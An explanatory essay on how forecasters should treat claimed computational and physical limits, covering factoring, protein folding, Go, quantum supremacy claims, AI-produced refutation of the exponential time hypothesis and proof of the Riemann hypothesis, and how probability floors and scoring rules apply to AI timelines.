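1. Dividing 41^2 by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43^2 leaves 200.
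2. Neither remainder is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400, which is 80^2.
3. Dividing 41 × 43 by 1,649 leaves 114, so 114^2 and 80^2 must differ by a multiple of 1,649.
4. That difference is (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194, so 1,649 probably shares a factor with 34.
5. It does, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

For a large N, the sieve collects many remainders with only small prime factors, because these are easy to combine into squares. The volunteers' computers ran about 1.6 × 10^17 instructions, which is close to the 1978 formula's estimate.

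Rivest said that his figure applied to known methods. The RSA keys that websites use today have about 617 digits and are likewise safe from ordinary computers using known methods. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number with a newer method, the number field sieve. That method would take far too long on 617 digits, but nobody has proved that every method must be slow.

### Shor's algorithm

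In 1994, the year RSA-129 was factored, Peter Shor of Bell Labs found a fast way to factor large numbers on a quantum computer. His algorithm searches for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has a period of 4. Half the period is 2, and 7^2 leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of that remainder, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15.

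For a 617-digit number, the period can be almost as long as the number itself, so no ordinary computer could write out the remainders until they repeat. A quantum computer holds a combination of a huge range of exponents and calculates all their remainders together. It then makes the amplitudes interfere so that they mostly cancel, except at values that reveal the period. The number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits, so doubling the digits multiplies the steps by about eight. Grover's algorithm only halves the effective length of a key.

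A similar algorithm breaks elliptic-curve keys, which protect many web connections and Bitcoin payments. The obstacle now is building the machine. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which make so many errors that engineers need hundreds or thousands of physical qubits to make one reliable qubit. In 2012 researchers estimated that breaking a 617-digit RSA key would take about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million in 2019, with a running time of eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, reduced it to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. He assumed the same hardware as in 2019, so the entire twentyfold reduction came from better methods.

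In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum estimated that a more efficient way of correcting errors would reduce the number of qubits needed to break RSA to below 100,000, though its design needs connections between distant qubits that are hard to build. The next month Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. Researchers at Caltech and the start-up Oratomic suggested that 26,000 qubits made of single atoms could do so in a few days. Google's Willow chip of 2024 has 105 qubits, so all of these machines are still far off. But a forecaster who took the 2012 figure as a fixed target would have been wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, before anyone had built a machine large enough to break either kind of key.

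### Levinthal's count of protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids could take about 10^300 shapes. Even a much simpler model, with 100 links that each have three possible positions, has 3^100 shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. A protein that tried 10^13 of those shapes a second would need about 10^27 years to try them all, yet real proteins often fold in seconds or less.

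Since proteins plainly do fold, Levinthal concluded that they do not fold by random search, and suggested that parts of the chain which form quickly guide the rest. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi calculated how little guidance is necessary. If each wrong position raises the energy by a few kT, the folding time in a simple model falls from 10^27 years to a biologically realistic one. The energy difference guides the protein in the way that clicks would help someone open a bicycle lock if each wheel clicked at its right digit.

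Predicting the final shape is a separate problem, though people have sometimes used Levinthal's count to explain why it was so hard. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape without searching through the possibilities or simulating the folding. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures already determined in laboratories. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two distant links in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. In a blind test that year, its predictions for about two-thirds of the proteins were roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements.

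Finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary protein chain is NP-hard in some simplified models of folding. AlphaFold's success depends on a narrower set of chains, the proteins that living things make, and evolution has kept mostly chains that fold reliably. AlphaFold also does worse on proteins with few known relatives, as one would expect, because it uses related sequences to predict a protein's shape.

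### Go and a tour of Sweden

The board game Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, so no computer could examine them all. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat humans at Go. Nineteen years later, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

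AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it could skip nearly all possible continuations. It did not solve Go, which would mean knowing the best result from the opening position and how to force it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by using a weakness that another program had found and that a perfect player would not have. Hut had forecast a date, and the number of positions was little help in estimating it, because a program can win without examining them all.

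In 1983 John Robson proved that, under Japanese rules, any program that plays Go perfectly on boards of every size needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. This limit applies to perfect play by any method, but beating a person on the standard 19 × 19 board is a different task.

Sometimes people can find the best possible answer without trying every candidate. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how researchers found the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. There are about 10^99,000 possible routes, far more than the 10^77 keys of a 256-bit cipher. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June other members of the project had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528, so his was at most 69 units longer than the shortest. In May 2004 they raised that lower bound to 855,597, which proved his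 route was the shortest. The calculation took the equivalent of 85 years on one processor.

They obtained the lower bound by solving easier versions of the problem, in which a route may, for example, use half of one road and half of another. The best answer to an easier version can't be longer than the shortest real route. They kept adding rules that every real route obeys until they closed the gap. Finding the shortest route is NP-hard in general, but that result concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how hard the map of Sweden is.

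### Google's 10,000 years

In October 2019 Google reported that its quantum chip Sycamore had completed a task in 200 seconds that would take the world's fastest supercomputer about 10,000 years. The chip ran a random sequence of operations on 53 qubits and measured them, repeating this a million times. Each measurement gave a string of 53 bits, and some strings came up more often than others. To produce a similar set of strings, an ordinary computer has to work out how likely the strings are.

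Google's estimate assumed a method that saves memory by repeating a lot of work, because the 2^53 amplitudes would not all fit in the supercomputer's main memory. IBM, which had built the supercomputer, replied within days that the amplitudes would fit on the machine's hard disks. It estimated, without running the calculation, that the job would then take two and a half days. In 2022 Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang reported producing a million suitable strings in about 15 hours on 512 GPUs.

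The researchers represented the circuit as a network and looked for an efficient order in which to combine its parts. They also took advantage of Sycamore's errors. Only about 0.2% of the chip's output carried the right pattern and the rest was noise, so a simulation needed only that much accuracy and could skip most of the calculation. In 2024 another group reported beating Sycamore's time with 1,432 GPUs.

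The 10,000-year estimate assumed known simulation methods. Google's researchers expected simulation to need less computation over time, but quantum chips to improve faster. In December 2024, the company announced that its Willow chip had taken five minutes to do a similar calculation that would take a supercomputer 10^25 years. Larger circuits are much harder to simulate, so this estimate may hold up longer, but it too is based on the best simulation method Google knew.

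### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In these cases people mostly knew that they were estimating how much work one method would take. A hardness conjecture is easier to mistake for a limit on the task, because it does refer to every method. Under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of n variables makes a formula with three-variable clauses true.

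Better methods had already lowered the known value of c. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method that takes about 1.62^n steps. The best later methods take about 1.33^n.

| Method | c | Steps for 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 1 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 1985 method | 0.69 | 8 × 10^20 |
| About 1.33^n | 0.41 | 2 × 10^12 |

Under the ETH, this progress has to stop somewhere above zero. The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 have no such stopping point. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the running time of OpenAI's in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows only polynomially, it is

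2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

where the O allows for a constant that the formula leaves out. In place of c there is now log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows and eventually falls below any c that anyone might choose. It shrinks very slowly. Going from a million variables to 10^100 only halves it.

Both algorithms count the settings that satisfy the formula. If the count is above zero, the answer to 3-SAT is yes. Cook lists the main steps of a simplified version by the computer scientist Shiva Kintali. The first is sparsification, a standard technique that replaces a formula with a manageable number of formulas that have few clauses. The second limits how often each variable occurs, and the third is a step that Kintali calls spectral replacement. The last is rational interpolation, which recovers a ratio of two polynomials from its values at several points.

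Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says an internal Claude model discovered the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Anthropic researchers then helped Claude improve the presentation. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI gave the same date for its own model's proof and said Lean had verified it a day later.

None of this speeds up computation in practice. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, cites an estimate that, if the hidden constant were 1, the version of OpenAI's algorithm checked in Lean would overtake brute force only beyond about 10^2,389 variables and the 1.33^n method only at about 10^46,000. Both numbers far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is around 10^80.

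### What Lean checked and what people have checked

Lean checks every inference in a proof, but it doesn't check whether the definitions in the file mean what people think they mean. Suppose a file defined a computational "step" so loosely that a computer could read a formula of any length in one step. A proof that some algorithm takes few steps could then be valid but have no bearing on the ETH. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) and Alkan describe the progress of the checking as of November.

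| What needs checking | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whether each step follows | Lean accepts both proofs, and volunteers have rerun them with independent checkers |
| Whether Lean proved the announced running time | OpenAI's Lean proof has (log log n)^2 in place of log log n, which is slower but would still refute the ETH |
| Whether the result holds for a standard model of a computer | Neither company had formalised this step, and outside researchers did so early in the month |
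| Whether the definitions match the textbook ETH | One volunteer has read both formal statements, but did not compare them with the papers |

AI did much of the checking as well. According to Novaknown, Anthropic disclosed in its paper that AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed version. Carlos Toledo, who worked on the third item in the table, disclosed that Claude agents wrote his connecting proof and that some of the steps were still in prose. Instances of one model may miss the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readers.

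Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are running the only organised human review. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. OpenAI's first version was so hard to read that a team spent ten days rewriting it. The three reviewers have warned that their involvement does not certify the claim. By 28 November they had issued no verdict and were planning to meet online before the end of the year. Impagliazzo told *Science* that he was still not 100% certain.

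Other experts are more confident. Fortnow said he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". He recommends an exposition by Ryan O'Donnell of Carnegie Mellon University, who worked through the argument and simplified it within days. Eurasia Review mentions another argument against the ETH by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, dated 25 November. Three days later, Cook (2026) wrote in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation was available.

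These shorter arguments are probably the best evidence so far, because a mismatch between a Lean file and a textbook would not affect a proof written in ordinary mathematical language. Still, experts can overlook errors for a long time. László Babai's celebrated algorithm for telling whether two networks have the same structure stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious mistake, which Babai repaired within days. The ETH is very likely false, but the reviewers have good reason to check the arguments slowly.

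### P versus NP, other limits and encryption

The ETH implies that P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP may still be true if the ETH is false. P = NP would require an algorithm for 3-SAT whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and the new algorithms are much slower than that. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) illustrates the gap with 2^√n, which is also subexponential, meaning that it eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c above zero. For 10,000 variables, 2^√n is about 10^30, while n^3 is 10^12.

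The result weakens the conditional limits more. Fortnow gives the example of Clique, the problem of finding the largest group in a network whose members are all connected to each other. Researchers had shown that if the ETH is true, Clique takes time exponential in the size of the network. Another limit, on comparing two strings of letters such as DNA sequences, relied on a stronger version of the hypothesis, which must be false if the ETH is. The usual method takes about n^2 steps for strings of n letters, or 10^12 for strings of a million letters, and the stronger hypothesis implied that no method could be much faster. Nobody has yet found a much faster method, but that argument no longer rules one out. Williams told the news agency AFP, in the interview that The Standard published, that the result opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing in many areas. OpenAI was more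 cautious, saying that the result "reopens questions about how much faster these tasks could become", as quoted in The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*.

As NDTV notes, the proofs don't directly break existing encryption. An attacker can write the search for a 128-bit AES key as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula needs thousands of extra variables for the cipher's internal steps, so the new algorithms would be far slower than trying the keys in turn. A cipher can also survive a subexponential attack. The quadratic sieve is subexponential, and RSA users responded to it and its successors by choosing longer keys.

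### Proofs that would confirm conjectured limits

AI systems have also produced proofs that, if correct, establish limits that were previously only conjectured. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the classes VP and VNP differ. VP contains families of formulas that a computer can evaluate with a modest number of additions and multiplications. VNP contains all of VP and includes the permanent. The lower bound for the permanent that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in November 2026 would prove his conjecture.

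The permanent of a 13 × 13 table is a sum of 13 × 12 × ... × 2 × 1 products, which is more than six billion. Computing it doesn't require that many steps, because a formula that Herbert Ryser published in 1963 gets the same answer in roughly 100,000. But the number of steps in Ryser's formula still slightly more than doubles each time the table grows by one row and column. People had looked for a fundamentally better method for decades, and if the new bound holds, none exists.

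kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that Anthropic's paper runs to about 70 pages and its Lean version to about 73,000 lines. According to the same article, the paper claims that the limit holds even for schemes that only approximate the permanent. NDTV reports that a second, independently written proof checker also accepted the Lean version. As with the ETH, people still have to confirm that the formal statements capture Valiant's conjecture.

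Even a correct proof would leave P versus NP open. Eurasia Review explains why with a map of Sweden. It gives every road a symbol, multiplies the symbols along each round trip, and adds the products for all possible trips. The new proofs imply that no small scheme of additions and multiplications computes this sum. But a program that only has to find one short trip doesn't need the sum. It can also compare numbers and take different steps depending on the result, which a scheme of additions and multiplications can't.

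Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured a limit on quantum algorithms that can access their input only by querying one piece of it at a time. If such an algorithm makes T queries, then for nearly all inputs an ordinary computer can estimate the probability of each of its answers, using a number of queries that grows no faster than a fixed power of T. An exponential quantum advantage would therefore need inputs with some special structure. Shor's algorithm doesn't contradict this, because it works on sequences that repeat, and almost no sequences do. The AI-produced Lean proof that Genewein and colleagues mention would prove this conjecture.

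So AI has produced evidence against one widely used limit and for two others. A forecaster can't assume that more capable mathematicians, human or artificial, will always find a way around a conjectured limit, since they may instead prove that the limit holds.

### A test for a claimed limit

A useful test of whether a limit binds the task is to look for a proof that covers all methods, as a lower bound must. Levinthal's count, Rivest's 40 quadrillion years and Google's 10,000 years all fail this test, because each gives the steps or time needed by one method or by the best methods known.

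Even when a proof covers every method, a forecaster has to check how it defines a method, which inputs it applies to and what it requires of an answer.

| Claimed limit | What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring a 617-digit number takes an ordinary computer too long | No proof exists | Any better method |
| Perfect Go takes exponential time | Every program, on boards of every size | Winning on a 19 × 19 board |
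| The permanent needs more than polynomially many steps | Every scheme of additions and multiplications | Programs that use other operations |
| Finding the shortest route through many places is NP-hard | Every program, if P ≠ NP | Particular maps, and routes that are nearly the shortest |
| Nobody can learn human-like behaviour from examples in a reasonable time | Every learning method, if a version of P ≠ NP holds | Data that is easier than the worst case |

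Researchers can also get the test wrong by assuming too much about unknown methods. In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published *SAT Requires Exhaustive Search*, which claimed to prove that no method for SAT, the version of 3-SAT with clauses of any length, does much better than brute force. That would imply P ≠ NP. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) replied that the proof relies on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. The proof therefore covers only algorithms that behave as assumed, although the article refers to every algorithm. According to Computational Complexity (2025), one of the article's authors was a deputy editor-in-chief of the journal, and the board members with relevant expertise whom Allender knew had not heard of the paper.

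Dettmers's case against AGI also fails the test, because he describes the resources that present chips and models need but doesn't prove that others must need as much. He may still be right about the next few years. Factoring has no proven lower bound useful to cryptographers either, yet in the 49 years since Gardner's column nobody has published a method that would let an ordinary computer factor a well-chosen 617-digit number.

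## How a limit should change a forecaster's probability

Assigning a probability of 0% to something the laws of physics seem to rule out is nearly always a mistake, because the forecaster may have misunderstood the laws, the task or the arithmetic. It is harder to say how far above zero the probability should be, and for some events it should still be one in a billion or less.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

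Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main study of that danger, spoke of a probability below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human reasoning is reliable enough to support such a number, because the chance of a mistake, including one by these physicists, is far greater than 10^-40.

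Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation like this gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. A forecaster wants the probability overall. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Here P(X | A) is the probability of the event if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose an argument implies that the chance of some event is one in a billion. A forecaster is 99% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks the event would have a 10% chance if it weren't. The calculation runs:

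1. The sound case contributes 0.99 × 10^-9, or about one in a billion.
2. The unsound case contributes 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001.
3. The total is 0.001000001, or about 0.1%.

The forecast is a million times higher than the argument's figure, and almost all of the forecast probability comes from the second step. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion, or even zero, would leave the forecast at 0.1%. The forecaster could lower the forecast only by checking the argument or finding a reason why the event would be unlikely even if the argument failed.

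Flawed arguments are common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments are especially likely to contain errors. One safety case for the American collider RHIC had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than the risk of two in a billion a year that the argument was supposed to establish.

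The case for RHIC did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth, the Moon and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs P(X | not A) as well as P(not A).

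Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats rock. The American designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, tested in 1954, understood the theory behind it but left one reaction out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons when they expected at most 8. Schneier's argument about 256-bit keys also has a much stronger theory than model, because the model leaves out reversible computers.

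### What it costs to say 0%

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened gets a penalty of log2(1/p) bits. The penalty is therefore infinite if the forecaster gave 0% to an event that then happens.

| Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 0.1% | 10 bits | 0.0014 bits |
| One in a billion | 30 bits | 0.0000000014 bits |
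| 0% | Infinite | 0 |

Under the logarithmic score, saying 0% instead of 0.1% reduces a forecaster's penalty by 0.0014 bits each time the event fails to happen. If the event happens even once, the penalty is infinite, and no number of later successes can make up for it. Other scoring rules are less severe. The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so the penalty is 1 for a wrong 0% and 0.998 for a wrong 0.1%. The logarithmic score is better suited to forecasts about impossible technologies because it penalizes a wrong forecast of one in a billion much more than a wrong forecast of one in a thousand.

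The logarithmic score also penalizes probabilities that are too high. If an event has a 0.1% chance, a forecaster who says 0.1% receives an average penalty of 0.011 bits. The average penalty is 0.030 bits for a forecast of one in a billion and 0.155 bits for a forecast of 10%. A forecaster who raises the probability a hundredfold out of caution therefore does worse than one who makes it a million times too small.

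### When the floor should be far lower

A forecaster who gave everything at least a 0.1% chance, because any argument might be wrong, would expect at least ten of 10,000 unrelated fantasies to come true. Decisions raise a similar problem, known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter, people can block almost anything by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim there are far from tiny. That may be right about AI, but the reply doesn't apply to fantasies, whose probabilities are tiny.

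Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that if dropping it might somehow destroy the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two risks cancel out. This reply helps someone decide whether to drop the pencil, but it doesn't give the probability of disaster. The formula is more useful for that because it only requires the probability to be at least P(not A) multiplied by P(X | not A), and P(X | not A) can be tiny.

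The clearest case is a lottery with ten million tickets. Someone who misunderstands the lottery has no reason to think that the mistake favours ticket 4,719,208, so even a 1% chance of a misunderstanding adds almost nothing to that ticket's chance of winning.

Perpetual motion is similar. Suppose an inventor says that his motor, built from magnets and copper wire, gives out more energy than it takes in. If conservation of energy has an exception, physicists would expect to find it in conditions they haven't explored, and engineers have been measuring magnets and copper wire for about 200 years. Even if the theory is wrong, the motor almost certainly doesn't work, so the inventor's claim deserves a probability far below 0.1%.

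Separate arguments for the same conclusion also lower the floor. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. The study that Mangano co-wrote used this approach, arguing that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. But arguments are rarely fully independent. These three all depend on physicists' understanding of gravity, so multiplying their chances of being flawed would understate the chance that all three are.

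The formula also lowers very high probabilities. A forecaster who is 99.9% sure that AI will match people by 2030 usually has an argument for it, such as a trend on a graph. Suppose the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and AI has a 20% chance of matching people by 2030 if the argument is flawed. The forecast then can't be above 92%.

### Early and late predictions about AI

Nobody has a calculation for AI that gives a probability anywhere near one in a billion. Forecasters rely on judgment, and they have made bad mistakes in both directions. The best-known mistakes, like lists of failed predictions, can't show how often forecasters are wrong, because they leave out the forecasts that were right.

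In 1997 Piet Hut said that Go might take a century, which was about eighty years too long. Even much closer to AlphaGo's success, according to a Cato Unbound essay, the consensus in the field was that a program able to beat a human champion was at least five to ten years away. The essay was a reply to Ryan Calo, a law professor who had put AI "somewhere between a century and infinity away" from approximating all of human thought. It argued that progress in programming can be sudden, so the necessary program might come next week, next century or never. That is a fair criticism of Calo's confidence, but it gives a forecaster almost no guidance.

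Scores on difficult tests have risen very quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that the best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch had since corrected many problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43.

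ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. The low score in March did not reflect a lasting limit.

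The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-range questions) and has checked how well they predict such scores. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on three earlier tests, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

### Forecasts of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better test of forecasters, because many had written down dates or probabilities. Some did so on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. A July 2025 copy of the site's question page *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021) also lists the Riemann forecast at that time. In November 2025, a smaller group on Metaculus gave a much later date. Zvi and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous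 problem* collected several forecasts from 2026.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 65 people on Metaculus | July 2025 | April 2044 |
| 21 people on Metaculus | November 2025 | December 2059 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | The 2040s |
| Terence Tao, mathematician | October 2026 | "Maybe 2050" |
| Metaculus | A week before the proof | 2035 |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | 10% for any further Millennium problem by the end of the year |
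| Claude | 2026 | 0.05% within a 40-day period |

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The superforecasters' 10% forecast received a log-score penalty of 3.3 bits, while Claude's 0.05% forecast received one of 11 bits. Claude had also said that any answer above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Zvi thinks Claude's biggest mistake was to ignore the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about a proof when one may already exist.

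The forecasts were better than their dates suggest, because the 65 forecasters with a median of 2044 also put a quarter of their probability before June 2030. But forecasters were slow to respond to news. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. Tao said "maybe 2050" about ten days later, and the Metaculus forecast was still 2035 in mid-November.

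Within a week of the proof, the probability on betting markets that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Zvi called this an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

The checking of the proof also shows how a forecaster can estimate P(A). Before the checking ended, the mathematician James Maynard told a reporter that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" the proof was right, as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. He trusted Lean to check the logic but warned that people had to make sure it was proving the right statement. Volunteers then addressed that doubt with two independent tools, which confirmed that the theorem matched the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

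Several separate programs also checked the 17 million lines of code. Mint reported that two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). After these checks, the chance that the proof is wrong must be far below Maynard's 1 or 2%.

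As of early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. This lack of understanding matters a great deal to mathematics, but it gives little reason to doubt the hypothesis.

### Simon, driverless cars and Brooks

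Optimists have made mistakes at least as large. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a person can do. More than sixty years later, they still can't. In the late 1950s he and Allen Newell also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty years for a computer to beat the champion.

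Companies made similar promises about driverless cars. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) describes how authorities ordered driverless taxis off the streets because they caused traffic jams, got in the way of emergency crews and occasionally injured bystanders. The best-known order stopped Cruise, while its rival Waymo kept operating.

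Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company has sold tens of millions of cleaning robots, thought the dates in most such promises were far too early. On 1 January 2018 he published dozens of forecasts, each saying that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or not in his lifetime, which he took to end in 2050. He based them on how much of each technology already existed. If nobody had shown it working even in a laboratory, he expected it to take a very long time, even if physics allowed it. If companies already used most of its parts on a large scale, he thought it might arrive fairly soon.

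Brooks published his latest scoring, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in mid-2026. He judged seven more forecasts, some up to 18 months early, which left 19 open. The table lists five of the seven.

| Forecast | Date he gave | His judgment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Right, since Waymo was in five major cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026 |
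| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | No earlier than 2027 | Right, since they were below 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Right, since nobody has reliably shown one doing even a single task |
| A city bans human drivers from a large area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | Right about 2027, but the later date is in grave danger |
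| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | No earlier than 2022, by 2026 | Right about 2022, too optimistic about 2026 |

This record is impressive compared with the promises of the time, but the wording of the forecasts makes it look better than it is. "No earlier than 2028" counts as right if the robot arrives in 2029, in 2090 or never. Such a forecast is wrong only if the technology arrives before the date given. Brooks says he was far too optimistic about research on robots for the elderly, yet he scores that forecast as correct. He also gave latest dates for space tourism, which he got wrong, and for the driving ban, which he expects to get wrong.

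He also had to decide whether to count Waymo's cars as driverless, because they can get help from remote staff, which he says is not what people promised in 2018. He relaxed his definition to include them and still expects to be right about the 50 cities. His less precise warnings have been less accurate. In January 2024 he wrote that another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, might be just around the corner, but it hasn't come in the nearly three years since.

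Brooks's method works well for technologies that have to succeed every day in many places. A driverless taxi has to handle road works, crowds at fireworks displays and doors that passengers leave open. A mathematical proof only has to succeed once, and a computer can check it the next day. This difference may explain why forecasters were too early about driverless cars and too late about the Riemann hypothesis, although a few famous cases can't establish a rule.

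### Under 0.1% by 2032, or about 20% by 2039

In late 2025 one essayist put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%, and perhaps under 0.01%. The essayist's main reason was that AI learns far too slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice to play the computer game StarCraft II at the highest level, while a professional needs at most 23 years. The essayist also argued that the world lacks the electricity and data to make up for this by training on more examples.

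Even if every step of the argument looked convincing, the formula would make 0.1% hard to defend. If AGI would have a 5% chance of arriving by 2032 were the argument wrong, the essayist would have to be more than 98% sure that the argument was right. The chance of a mistake in one's own reasoning is a good reason to give a more cautious number, whatever other people think. The essayist mentions an impulse to do so but dismisses it as a wish to agree with them.

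The essayist also claimed that language models had never produced a correct and new idea in any scientific or technical field, and took this as a sign that they can't go beyond their training data. The mathematical results of 2026 have since contradicted this supporting claim. The main argument may still be right, because the results don't show that AI now learns as quickly as people do, but a forecaster should trust it less than before.

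The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a very different answer when surveyed between April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

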